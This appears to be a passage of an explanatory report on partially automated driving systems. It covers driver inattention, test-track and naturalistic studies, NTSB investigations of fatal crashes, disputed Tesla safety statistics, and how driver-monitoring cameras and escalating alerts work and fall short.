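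The systems' names cannot explain most of the differences among regular users. "Autopilot" and "ProPILOT Assist" both refer to a pilot, yet Autopilot users were three and a half times as likely as ProPILOT Assist users to be comfortable not watching the road. Super Cruise has the most modest name of the three but the most confident users. Its design may influence drivers more than its name does, because being allowed to let go of the wheel seems to reassure them each time they use the system. ProPILOT Assist requires hands on the wheel and keeps steering along with the driver, which regularly reminds the driver that the job is shared.

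## Does the lost attention lead to late reactions and crashes?

Drivers who stop watching a partially automated car react late when it fails, and people have died as a result. Some drivers also fail to react to a hazard they are looking straight at. Nobody knows yet whether partially automated cars crash more often than similar cars without the automation, because most available crash figures compare unlike things.

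### Watching the obstacle and hitting it

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested what drivers do when a nearly perfect system fails. The 106 participants were Volvo employees who did not work on developing automation. On a test track, each supervised a Volvo that steered itself and followed a lead car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the lead car swerved around either a dummy of a stopped car or a full garbage bag in the lane. The driver then had about three seconds before reaching the object.

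In the first experiment, 30 people were told that the car could drive itself for the whole trip but that they should supervise it. The car gave them no reminders. All of them looked away from the road for more than two seconds at least once, 11 did so for more than eight seconds, and one stared at the center of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds. One was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself two seconds before impact, and only one person had started to steer by then, so the experiment could not show how many would have crashed without the braking.

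In the other two experiments the car neither braked nor warned the driver, but the 76 participants had more help. They got written instructions that they were responsible for safety, and the car displayed a message if they looked away too long. In the third experiment, participants also had half an hour of training, which explained that the car would not detect objects on the road. Half of them also got reminders to hold the wheel.

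The reminders made drivers look ahead more. Between 10 and 15 seconds before the obstacle, drivers with reminders looked ahead 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the first experiment. Nobody in the second experiment looked away for more than eight seconds, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) still hit the obstacle.

| Instructions and reminders | Drivers | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Written manual; reminders to watch the road | 16 | 5 (31%) |
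| Training; reminders to watch the road | 30 | 7 (23%) |
| Training; reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |

Chance could easily explain the differences between the rows. For the two trained groups, the odds ratio for crashing with the hands-on reminders is 1.4 (interval about 0.4 to 4.5), so the experiment can't show whether holding the wheel helps. But holding the wheel is not enough to prevent a crash, since seven of the nine people who crashed in the group with reminders had their hands on it.

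Victor and colleagues conclude that a driver can look at a threat without expecting to have to act on it. The driver has to see the obstacle and also predict correctly that the car will not respond to it. One participant was about to steer around the bag but held back, thinking that the car would do it. The researchers compare this to two players who each leave a fly ball to the other. The driver's hesitation also resembles the stricter response criterion in vigilance experiments.

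Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who didn't. But they gave the ratings afterward, and someone who has just hit an obstacle may cite trust to explain why they did nothing. Seeing the car fail didn't reliably make drivers more alert. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before the bag appeared. Six of the 16 drivers let it drift, and five of them later hit the bag.

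The paper's summary says that the drivers crashed with their eyes on the obstacle. That is true of the second experiment but too simple for the third, in which six of the 16 people who crashed had looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who avoided the obstacle. Where people looked still mattered, but it did not fully explain the crashes.

The 28% is also a poor estimate of how often drivers would hit an obstacle on real roads. Two of the five people who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had chosen not to intervene, and some participants reasoned that a collision in a controlled test would probably be harmless. No group drove manually, so we can't tell how many ordinary drivers would have hit an obstacle that appeared three seconds ahead. With 76 people, the true share for this test could be from about 19% to 39%.

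### What a driver has to do after looking away

Drivers who look away for longer may not react more slowly once they look back at the road. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving* (Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues, 2016), people sat in a stationary car and did visual tasks of various lengths. A road scene then appeared, and they pressed a button if it contained a hazard. The length of the task did not affect how many imminent hazards they detected or how quickly they detected them. The researchers suggest that an imminent hazard straight ahead captures attention automatically, so a car could help distracted drivers by directing their eyes to it.

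The experiment measured reactions only from the moment the scene appeared, but a real hazard can appear while the driver is still reading a screen. If it appears at a random point in a four-second look away, the driver sees it two seconds late on average. The danger of a long glance would then come mostly from this delay rather than from any impaired thinking afterward. This result applies only to hazards that are already imminent. With a less immediate hazard, such as slowing traffic three cars ahead, the driver may need to have seen what happened before looking up.

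Drivers also have to steer well after they take over. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment in which Navarro and colleagues compared how people avoided an obstacle after automatic steering and in manual driving. People looked farther ahead with automatic steering, but they were less stable once they took the wheel, swinging farther to the side and coming closer to a collision. This may be because a driver's gaze normally guides the hands, and automatic steering interrupts that link.

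On real roads, drivers seem to respond quickly when the car asks them to take over. In a month-long trial of Super Cruise, Gershon and colleagues recorded about one request every 21 miles. Most drivers had a hand on the wheel within 1.5 seconds. Drivers with both hands off the wheel took 2.4 seconds to resume steering, compared with 1.8 seconds for those who already had a hand on it. At 70 mph, a car travels about 19 meters in the extra 0.6 seconds. Drivers' visual attention to the road did not start to return for about six seconds.

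Those delays probably did little harm, since Super Cruise keeps the car in its lane until the driver steers. Three quarters of the requests also came in daylight, and nine in ten on dry roads. The trial measured how drivers respond to a request, unlike Volvo's track test, in which drivers faced an obstacle without one.

There is little systematic evidence about silent failures on public roads. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* quotes a Tesla user who said of one disengagement, "I was just not paying attention, and it threw me off." Two former Tesla employees told Reuters (2026) that they had seen clips of drivers taking over at the last second when Full Self-Driving (FSD) failed to recognize pedestrians in crosswalks. Reuters did not see the clips. These accounts show that near misses happen, but not how often.

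### What investigators inferred at Williston and Mountain View

On May 7, 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on was traveling at 74 mph when it hit the side of a truck that was turning left across the highway. Neither the driver nor the car had braked. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off the roof, and the driver died.

The NTSB used the car's records to reconstruct how attentive the driver had been. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. The wheel sensor detected his hands seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, and the car showed seven warnings to hold the wheel. He last used the controls almost two minutes before the crash, when he changed the cruising speed. The investigators calculated that he could have had the truck in view for up to 10.4 seconds. They found no sign of fatigue, alcohol or drugs, and his phone records showed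 no call or text near the time of the crash. The phone and one of his laptops were too badly damaged for investigators to rule out other use.

In its summary, the NTSB named two causes: the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's "inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation". The evidence for overreliance is good, but the evidence for inattention is weaker. The Board argued that a hand on the wheel gives little indication of where a driver is looking, and the same must be true of a hand off the wheel. The remaining evidence for inattention is that he did not react. According to a witness, the Tesla came over the rise before the truck began to turn, so the truck was plainly in the driver's way for less than 10.4 seconds. He may have been looking elsewhere, or he may have been watching the truck and waiting for the car to brake, like some of the drivers on Volvo's track.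 The car's systems were not designed to detect crossing traffic.

The evidence of distraction is much stronger in the other crash. On March 23, 2018, in Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered a Tesla Model X out of its lane and into the paved wedge between the highway and an exit ramp. The car sped up from 63 to 71 mph in the last five seconds and hit the end of a concrete barrier, killing the driver. The crash cushion there was still damaged from an earlier collision.

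The NTSB found from logs on the driver's phone that a strategy game was in the foreground when the car crashed. The game had also been active during his drive to work on each of the four previous mornings, while Autopilot was on. In the 11.5 minutes before the crash, the phone used an average of 204 kilobytes of data a minute, about what an online game uses, compared with less than one kilobyte a minute while he slept. The car detected no force on the wheel in the last six seconds. Because the logs couldn't show whether he was holding the phone, the NTSB wrote only that the game had "likely" distracted him.

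He also knew that Autopilot could steer toward that wedge. His family and a friend said he had complained about it many times, and the Board found two similar incidents in a month of the car's records, one of them four days before the crash. Yet he was probably playing a game as he approached the wedge again. The trained drivers who hit the obstacle on Volvo's track had also been told what the system could not do.

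In all these crashes, as in the two fatal Ford BlueCruise crashes of 2024, nobody braked. But the Board's files leave out equally distracted drivers who looked up in time, so they can show that inattention contributed to a particular death but not how often inattention leads to one. Fridman and colleagues' 2019 study of Tesla drivers had the opposite gap, since it sampled only moments when Autopilot disengaged.

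### Do cars with partial automation crash more or less?

IIHS made one of the fairer comparisons (Cicchino, 2024). According to the NTSB's summary, the study compared Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017 that had partial automation to the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. After accounting for differences in headlights and visibility, it found that the cars with partial automation did not have a lower crash rate. IIHS concluded that these systems are mainly a convenience.

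A comparison of whole cars does not depend on when owners choose to switch the system on, a choice that distorts most other figures. But it dilutes any effect. If a tenth of owners' crashes would happen on the roads where they use the system, and it cuts crashes there by 30%, their total falls by only 3%, which is very hard to detect. A 30% rise would be just as hard to detect. The study is therefore good evidence against a large overall benefit, but much weaker evidence that the systems make no difference while they are on. It also includes no cars newer than 2019 models.

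In June 2026 Jessica Jermakian, who leads vehicle research at IIHS, said of ACC and lane centering, "We don't see a benefit from that type of technology," and added that people are more likely to be distracted with it (Motor1, *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*). A month later the institute's president, David Harkey, told WTOP (2026) that partial automation "can also have a positive safety benefit", though he too worried about distraction. The statements are compatible because Jermakian was describing the data and Harkey a possibility, for which he cited no study. Both articles are more definite about the benefits of emergency braking, and Motor1 reports that front crash prevention halves front-to-rear collisions.

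### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla claims a much larger benefit. In July 2025 its finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, called a car on FSD ten times safer, and in November Elon Musk claimed 85% fewer crashes, a roughly sevenfold reduction, in a chart he showed shareholders.

The tenfold figure is based on different kinds of crash. Tesla compared its own crashes in which airbags deployed with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former statistician for the federal regulator, redid the comparison for Reuters using only airbag crashes. He found that Teslas using FSD or Autopilot traveled about three times as far between crashes as the average vehicle. The newer sevenfold claim, which covers only FSD, has the same mismatch, and a similar correction would reduce it to a little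 over twofold.

Benedetti warned that even the threefold figure does not mean that the system is three times safer. Several other choices favor Tesla:

- Teslas on US roads are 4.1 years old on average and the whole fleet is 12.8 years old, so the comparison credits FSD with the benefits of newer cars in general.
- Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was on within five seconds of it, while the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. A driver who takes over from a failing system ten seconds before impact drops out of Tesla's count.
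- Some crashes may never reach Tesla. A letter to the regulator from Senator Markey's office (2026) points out that a car sends no data if the crash destroys its transmitter, so the most severe crashes may be the likeliest to go missing.

Drivers also use FSD mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer. If every car, automated or not, had one crash per million highway miles and three per million city miles, people who drive 30% of their miles on highways would average 2.4 crashes per million miles. Cars with FSD on, at 80% highway miles, would average 1.4. FSD would look 1.7 times safer even though it prevented no crashes.

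Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers Reuters consulted called Tesla's report misleading marketing. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions and keeps its underlying crash data secret, so outsiders can't correct the figures. This doesn't show that FSD is dangerous, and part of the reported advantage may be real, but the published figures can't show how much.

The crash rates also reflect the car and a supervising driver together. Musk told the same shareholders that, after a close look at the safety statistics, Tesla would "allow you to text and drive, essentially". Crash rates from drivers who have to watch the road cannot justify that step, because Tesla would first need to know how many crashes those drivers prevented.

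### Why federal incident counts cannot rank the systems

Since July 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required carmakers to report certain crashes that happen within 30 seconds of a Level 2 system being in use. The rule covers crashes that kill someone, send someone to a hospital, involve a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, set off an airbag, or leave a vehicle needing a tow.

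The NTSB found that by the end of 2025 Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total. The next two makers had filed 99 and 60, and no other maker had filed more than 31. These counts depend heavily on how each company learns of a crash, so they don't by themselves show that Tesla's system is the most dangerous. Tesla's cars notify the company automatically, and 83% of its reports began that way. Ford's data programs don't transmit whether an airbag has deployed, and most of its reports with a known source came from drivers or their representatives. Ford learned of one of its fatal 2024 crashes from an online forum. A company that gets better at detecting its own crashes will therefore look worse in the federal figures.

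Automatic reporting doesn't explain the whole gap. Without those reports, Tesla would still have about 415 crashes, four times as many as the next maker, and some of the crashes its cars reported would surely have become known in other ways. The rest of the gap could come from more cars with the system, more miles with it on, more use on city streets, a worse system, or less attentive drivers. These explanations can't be separated using the crash count alone.

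NHTSA's crash data don't include the miles driven with the system on, which are needed to compare crash rates. If one maker has 500 crashes in a billion such miles and another has 50 in 50 million, the second has a tenth of the crashes but twice the crash rate. In a statement quoted in a letter from Senator Markey's office, NHTSA acknowledges that its data have not been "normalized or adjusted by any measure of exposure". After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA collect this mileage data. NHTSA never did, and in 2026 the NTSB closed the recommendation and recorded NHTSA's action as unacceptable. The NTSB's new recommendations on crash data would make cars notify their makers of crashes and record what the automation was doing. Neither change would provide the mileage, which the senators requested again in June 2026.

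### How distraction could rise without more crashes

Drivers using partial automation look away for longer, yet the IIHS study found no clear difference in crash rates. Both findings can be right, because a crash usually requires the car and the driver to miss the same hazard. Let m₀ be the share of hazards that a manual driver fails to handle, m the share that a supervising driver fails to handle, and q the share that the automation fails to handle. If the car's failures and the driver's are unrelated, automation leaves the number of crashes unchanged when

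q × m = m₀

If a manual driver fails to handle one hazard in 1,000 and a supervising driver fails to handle one in 50, the supervising driver fails 20 times as often. But if the automation handles 95% of hazards (q = 0.05), the share that neither handles is still one in 1,000. With a system that handled more than 95%, distracted supervising drivers would be safer than attentive manual ones, and with one that handled less, they would be less safe.

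The formula's weak point is its assumption that the car's failures and the driver's lapses in attention are unrelated. Drivers who look up when they see roadworks ahead are watching when the car is most likely to fail, which would make crashes rarer than the formula predicts. The Utah commuters and MIT's Tesla drivers showed some of this skill. Crashes would be more common than predicted in situations such as a stopped car on an empty highway at night, which some systems cannot reliably detect and the driver has no reason to expect. Victor and colleagues found another link between the two, as some drivers failed to act because they expected the car to. Rare crashes of this kind could kill people without visibly changing the average crash rate, especially if the automation also prevented many minor crashes.

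### What data would settle it

Regulators would need the miles driven with each system on, broken down by road type and speed, and crash data from makers that all detect crashes automatically and define them the same way. Waymo, whose robotaxis have no driver, already makes a roughly similar comparison. It compares its cars' airbag crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, adjusting for road type, according to Reuters.

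To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in crash rates over equal mileage, researchers need about 350 crashes in one group and 280 in the other, which is a large but attainable number. All the makers other than Tesla filed only about 430 reports combined in four and a half years, so most makers could not answer the question alone.

Crash rates would combine the effects of better control and worse attention. To isolate attention, researchers could use the driver-facing cameras already in many cars to compare where drivers looked in the seconds before crashes with where the same drivers looked at ordinary moments on similar roads with the system on. If drivers looked away from the road much more often before crashes, lost attention would probably be causing some of those crashes, even if the cars were safer overall.

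An experiment would give the clearest answer. A carmaker could ask owners to volunteer, switch lane centering off for a randomly chosen half of them, and count every crash in both groups. Random assignment would prevent differences in who buys these cars and when they use the system from distorting the result. But the effect might be small because owners do much of their driving with the system off, so the trial might need hundreds of thousands of cars.

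## Do attention reminders and driver-facing cameras keep drivers watching?

Attention reminders usually get drivers to do whatever the car checks for, such as moving the wheel or looking up. There is much less evidence that they keep drivers watching the road. In a month-long trial, people new to Tesla's Autopilot learned to respond to its reminders before they escalated, but they also took their hands off the wheel more. Driver-facing cameras measure attention more directly, yet in two fatal crashes in 2024, Ford's camera software rated the drivers attentive until impact.

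### What the sensors measure

A steering-torque sensor responds only to turning force, so it can miss a hand that rests on the wheel without moving it, and it can't distinguish a hand from a knee. Some cars instead have a touch sensor, which detects contact without force, but neither type detects where the driver is looking.

A driver-facing camera measures gaze more directly. Ford mounts one on the steering column, and software uses the position of the driver's head and eyes to assign each look to a zone, such as the windshield, the center screen, the instrument panel or a footwell. Only looks at the windshield count as watching the road, and a timer runs while the driver looks anywhere else.

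When the driver fails the check, the car gives increasingly strong reminders. Carmakers start gently to avoid annoying or startling people, then add sound or vibration, because a driver who is reading a phone won't see an icon on the dashboard. In a 2022 Ford using BlueCruise, a message and a chime come on after the driver looks away for five seconds straight. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, only the message appears at first, and the chime follows three seconds later. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds continuous sound and vibration, and then brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop.

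The 2020 Tesla Model 3 that Mueller and colleagues studied had four stages:

1. A grey icon, a flashing blue light and a written message appear on the center screen.
2. The icon turns red and a tone sounds.
3. Two tones sound.
4. A continuous tone sounds, the car slows down, and Autosteer stays off for the rest of the drive.

The fourth stage combines a slowdown with a lockout. Slowing the car limits the harm if the driver is asleep or ill, and the lockout penalizes drivers who deliberately ignore the reminders. Many regular users find ordinary reminders only mildly annoying but strongly dislike lockouts.

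Ford did not design its camera software to detect drowsiness or intoxication. Ford's separate drowsiness warning relies on variations in the driver's steering, so it does not work while the car steers itself.

### A month of Autopilot reminders

In Mueller and colleagues' trial, Autopilot monitored drivers with the torque sensor alone. Over the month, the 14 newcomers drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles. All but 72 ended at the first stage.

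| Week | First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

From the first week to the fourth, the rate of first-stage alerts rose by 26% (interval 15% to 38%) and the rate of escalated alerts fell by 64% (23% to 83%). The fall is less certain than the rise because it is based on only 38 escalations in the first week and nine in the fourth.

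The drivers seem to have learned the timing of the reminders, finding what Mueller and colleagues call "windows of opportunity" for other activities. Around first-stage alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month. Looks away from both the road and the center screen rose by 9 points, and so did time spent on tasks unrelated to driving. After an alert ended, drivers took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner in the fourth week than in the first. IIHS president David Harkey said that people trained to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do exactly that.

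First-stage alerts rose 26%, but the share that began while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel fell from 80% in the first week to 43% in the fourth. Most of the first-week alerts therefore went to drivers who were holding the wheel but not moving it enough. If those percentages apply to all first-stage alerts, the rate of alerts to drivers with no hands on the wheel rose from about 50 to about 190 per 1,000 miles, while the rate for drivers already holding it fell from about 210 to 140.

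The first-stage alert also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road, mirrors and windows 77% of the time before an alert and 56% of the time during it. The drop came from looking more at the center screen, where the message appears, which rose from 12% to 32% of the time. The average first-stage alert lasted only three seconds, and drivers' eyes returned to the road afterward.

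#### What the drivers learned

Mueller and colleagues conclude that robust safeguards can shape safer behavior, since escalating reminders changed what drivers did immediately and over the month. The drops in escalations and lockouts support this. But in 31 of the 46 escalated alerts where coders could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was on the wheel when the alert began. The same was true of eight of the nine lockouts they could check. Some newcomers probably didn't realize that holding the wheel was not enough, and part of the improvement may simply come from their learning this.

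Misunderstanding can't explain all of the escalations. Drivers spent about half of the ten seconds before an escalated alert on tasks unrelated to driving, compared with about a quarter before an ordinary alert. Each extra 10 percentage points of time on such tasks raised the odds of escalation by about 9%.

The 16 lockouts involved only four drivers, one of whom had 12. That driver's lockouts became less frequent and shorter, which Mueller and colleagues take as a sign that lockouts deter persistent misuse. The same driver tried to switch Autopilot back on after three of the 12, once within two seconds. Two other drivers did the same after theirs, so they had either missed the message or not understood it. The trial shows that a few people need a lockout, but it can't show how well lockouts work in general because one driver had three quarters of them.

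The trial also lacked a comparison group with weaker reminders or none. The researchers coded behavior only around the alerts, so their data don't show whether drivers watched the road more or less over whole trips, or how often they looked away between alerts.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that cars could use a driver's recent record, including how often alerts have sounded and how far they escalated, to start the next alert sequence sooner or at a stronger stage. Ford's software did nothing like this in San Antonio.

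### The last 30 seconds in San Antonio

The driver in the San Antonio crash received two reminders, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before he hit the stopped Honda. Each sounded because he had looked away continuously for at least five seconds. The NTSB could not tell whether he had looked away for five seconds or eight, because the car recorded the chimes but not where he was looking.

At the second chime, the Honda was about 880 feet ahead on a straight, lit road. The driver must have looked up, since the warnings stopped, but within three seconds he was looking at the center screen again. BlueCruise began its warning sequence from the beginning for each lapse.

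The car recorded where the driver was looking every fifth of a second for the last five seconds. The next table shows Ford's timer over those five seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Where he looked | Timer at the end of the look |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Center screen, 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road, 0.4 s | Reset to 0 |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Center screen, 1.6 s | 1.6 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road, 0.4 s | Reset to 0 |
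| 1.2 to 0.2 | Center screen, 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road, 0.2 s | Reset to 0 |

He spent 4.0 seconds looking at the screen and 1.0 second looking at the road. (One passage of the NTSB's report puts his total time looking at the road at 0.4 seconds or less, but the road glances it lists add up to 1.0 second, and 0.4 is the longest single glance.) Each look at the road, however brief, reset the timer, so it never reached a third of the five seconds needed to set off a warning. Under this rule, a driver could look away for more than nine tenths of a trip without hearing a chime.

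Such short looks give drivers little protection. In laboratory work that the NTSB cites, people could often spot a hazard from less than half a second of driving video when half of the clips contained one. When only 1% of the clips did, people who got a brief look missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards. Traffic was sparse that night, so the driver had little reason to expect a stopped car.

#### Would a stricter rule have warned him?

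For its top scores, Euro NCAP, the European program that rates new cars for safety, requires cars to warn the driver when glances away from the road add up to 10 seconds within any 30-second period. Only a forward look of at least two seconds resets the count.

The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before impact, well over that limit. It added the four seconds in the table to five to eight seconds for each chime. But the first chime sounded 29 seconds before impact, so nearly all of the look that triggered it came before the 30-second window. The known looks inside the window total 10 to 13 seconds, which only just reaches the limit.

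A warning would probably still have come in time to matter, because the limit applies to any 30-second period, not only the last one before impact. Counting both long looks away, the total would have reached 10 seconds at some point between 14 and 8 seconds before impact. None of his looks at the road in the last five seconds was long enough to reset the count, so the warning would presumably have continued or returned.

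All of this assumes that he didn't look at the road for two seconds straight between his two long looks away. He had at least 13 seconds to do so, and the records don't show whether he did. If he did, the count would have restarted, and his known looks away after that total between 9 and 12 seconds. The rule might then have warned him only in the last three seconds, or not at all.

Euro NCAP's other limit, on single looks, requires a warning after three seconds instead of Ford's five, so each chime would have come at least two seconds sooner, which is about 220 feet at the Ford's speed. It is unknown whether earlier warnings would have saved the Honda's driver, since the Ford's driver had already responded to two warnings by looking up and then going back to the screen.

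### Philadelphia: eyes forward, on a phone

Better glance counting would not have helped in the Philadelphia crash eight days later. At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, 2024, a disabled Toyota Prius was stopped in the left lane of Interstate 95, in a work zone, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A 23-year-old woman driving a Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise in hands-free mode hit the Elantra at 72 mph, killing two men, one standing in the road and the other getting out of his car.

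Twenty-six seconds before the crash, the driver received a chime for looking away, and the camera software recorded her eyes as back on the road three seconds later. It recorded her gaze as on the road for all of the last five seconds before impact and rated her attentive with high confidence. But the photograph it saved two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, in front of her. Investigators put another driver in the same position in an identical car, and whenever he looked at a phone held between his eyes and the road, the software recorded that he was looking at the windshield.

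The phone was one of several problems. The NTSB estimates from a hospital test that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per deciliter at the time of the crash, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired. A later test also found the active ingredient of cannabis. At the work zone's 45 mph speed limit, she would have had a clear view of the Elantra for nearly eight seconds, compared with about five at 71 mph, or possibly less if the car ahead of her, which swerved around the stopped cars, was blocking her view.

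Ford's software allowed that speed. An optional BlueCruise feature adjusts the cruising speed to the posted limit, but drivers can set it to run up to 20 mph over. The NTSB named alcohol and distraction as the probable cause, and listed her speeding and Ford's handling of speed as contributing factors. Someone this impaired might well have crashed an ordinary car, so the case is better evidence of a gap in the monitoring than of the harm that gap caused.

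### What the rules require

Rules for driver monitoring differ widely, and the United States has no binding one.

| Source of the rule | Binding on carmakers? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, for new models since 2024 and all new cars since July 2026 | A system that monitors gaze and warns distracted drivers, in manual and automated driving |
| Euro NCAP | No, but needed for a top rating | Warnings after 3 seconds away, or 10 seconds in 30; detection of a phone held at the wheel |
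| IIHS | No, but it publishes ratings | Accurate tracking of head and eyes; detection of a phone-like object in the hand; resistance to tampering |
| NTSB, 2026 | No, a recommendation to the US regulator | Warnings for accumulated short looks; telling a look at the road from a look at a phone in front of it; alerts timed to keep looks away short |

Some drivers deliberately fool the sensors, which is the kind of tampering IIHS tests for. Consumer Reports also rates these systems and has reached different verdicts from IIHS on some of the same cars, which is unsurprising because there is no official standard for what a good system must do.

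The NTSB investigates crashes but can't write regulations. In 2017 it asked six carmakers that checked drivers' attention only by measuring force on the steering wheel to find a better method. It now considers five of their responses acceptable and one unacceptable. In 2020, after the Mountain View crash, it asked the US regulator, NHTSA, to work with SAE International to develop performance standards for driver monitoring, and then to require them. In July 2025 NHTSA told the NTSB that SAE had shown little interest and that NHTSA could write the standards alone. NHTSA presented early research results that November, but by the end of March 2026 it had made no regulatory progress.

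The NTSB then closed the 2020 requests and replaced them with the one in the table. It was still waiting for a reply to the new request when it published its report. It asked Ford to make the same changes in its new cars.

NHTSA has been more active on other driver-assistance features than on driver monitoring. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle*, a 2026 Model Y was the first car to pass new driver-assistance tests in the agency's rating program. Those tests cover crash-avoidance features, such as braking for pedestrians, not whether the driver is watching. In 2022, NHTSA listed driver monitoring as a technology it might add to the program within five to ten years, and the NTSB replied that such systems "are far from novel technologies".

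A stricter rule would also cause more false alarms, which teach people to ignore warnings or look for ways around them. The Tesla owners filmed in Virginia looked away from the road for an average of 6.9 seconds in every 30, including glances at mirrors, so many ordinary 30-second periods would come close to Euro NCAP's 10-second threshold. Resetting the count after two seconds of looking ahead probably prevents most of these false alarms, since attentive drivers usually look ahead for that long between checks. A count that continues through brief looks at the road is a better test than Ford's timer, because the San Antonio driver never looked ahead for two full seconds in the five seconds before his crash.

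The NTSB's case for stricter monitoring is well reasoned, but it draws on crash records and glance research, not on a trial in which stricter alerts prevented crashes. Even effective warnings also seem to have limits. On Volvo's test track, reminders kept most drivers looking ahead, yet more than a quarter of the drivers hit the obstacle.

### Tesla's recall and the texting statement

Tesla has changed its driver monitoring considerably since the trial with the 14 newcomers. In December 2023 it recalled about 2.03 million cars (Digital Trends' figure) because NHTSA had concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers might not be enough to prevent misuse. The recall's software update made the warnings more prominent and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. The following spring, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was sufficient.

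By late 2025, drivers could lose access to Full Self-Driving (FSD) after the cabin camera detected five attention violations, according to EVXL's *Elon Musk Says Tesla FSD Allows Texting While Driving Despite 49-State Ban* (2025). The earlier lockout was less severe, lasting only until the end of the trip.

Elon Musk then announced a looser standard. On December 4, 2025, a Tesla owner asked him on X whether FSD version 14.2.1 allowed drivers to text, and he answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Rogelberg (2025) notes in *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text* that texting at the wheel is illegal in every state except Montana. In its Model Y manual, Tesla also told drivers not to use handheld devices with Autopilot on, and said the car would display a reminder if the camera saw one. Musk was describing what the software would allow, which doesn't change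 the law or who is liable after a crash.

Surrounding traffic is a questionable guide to when texting is safe, because the main danger may not be a nearby car that brakes or changes lanes. On the nearly empty road in San Antonio, the hazard was a single stopped car that the driver had no reason to expect and that his system was not built to brake for. Software that relaxed its checks in light traffic would monitor drivers least in those conditions. FSD may detect stopped cars better than BlueCruise 1.0, which would reduce the danger.

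Since then, official pressure on Tesla has grown, though little of it concerns how closely the car monitors the driver:

- NHTSA, in a letter to Tesla, objected to a function that recommends FSD when the driver may not be able to supervise continuously. It said this could encourage drowsy or impaired people to use the system, and asked Tesla to confirm that it still requires an attentive driver at all times.
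- In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation of FSD to an engineering analysis, a stage that typically comes before a recall, as Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) notes. It covers about 3.2 million cars. The question is whether FSD recognizes that glare or dust is blinding its cameras and warns the driver.
- In September a Democratic member of the House urged NHTSA to act on drivers who sleep with Autopilot or FSD on, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

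If the driver in the Fairfield crash a month later was asleep with FSD on, the camera did not wake him or stop the car in time.

Tesla has not followed Musk's reply with written permission, and version 15 still requires drivers to watch the road. But the company is loosening its checks on some American drivers while tightening them on Dutch drivers. This suggests that regulators affect how strict the monitoring is at least as much as the technology does.

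### Does it help to let drivers steer too?

Reminders come only after a driver has stopped doing what the car checks for. Shared steering leaves the driver some of the work, so there is less temptation to stop. Engineers lower the force needed to override the automatic steering. The car then holds the center of the lane less exactly, and drivers can feel this, which discourages them from relying on it too much. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024), whose work the NTSB cites, found that this design improved drivers' engagement, though the benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel.

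In the IIHS survey, owners of Ford's and Nissan's systems, which share the steering with the driver, were 36% more likely than General Motors and Tesla owners to say they would steer toward one side of the lane on a clear, uneventful highway. They were also 26% more likely to say so when passing a truck that was touching the lane line, and 29% more likely when the truck had been weaving. On the clear road, the two groups gave similar answers about keeping their hands on the wheel, and their answers differed only around the truck. Shared steering may therefore make drivers readier to step in when they see trouble without making them hold the wheel the rest of the time.

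Alexandra Mueller, who led the survey, suggests that drivers are less willing to intervene when they have to reactivate the system each time they do. Super Cruise, unlike Autopilot, can resume by itself once the car is centered and the driver stops steering, so comparing owners of the two systems would be a simple test of this explanation. The survey can't rule out that Ford and Nissan buyers are simply more cautious than Tesla and Cadillac buyers.

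The NTSB nevertheless considers designs that keep drivers engaged a stronger approach than warnings, and has asked the US Department of Transportation to issue guidelines that promote them. However, shared steering can't do much for a driver who isn't touching the wheel. BlueCruise allows hands-free driving, and in the seconds before the two fatal crashes, the San Antonio driver apparently had his hands off the wheel and the Philadelphia driver seems to have been resting her forearms on it.
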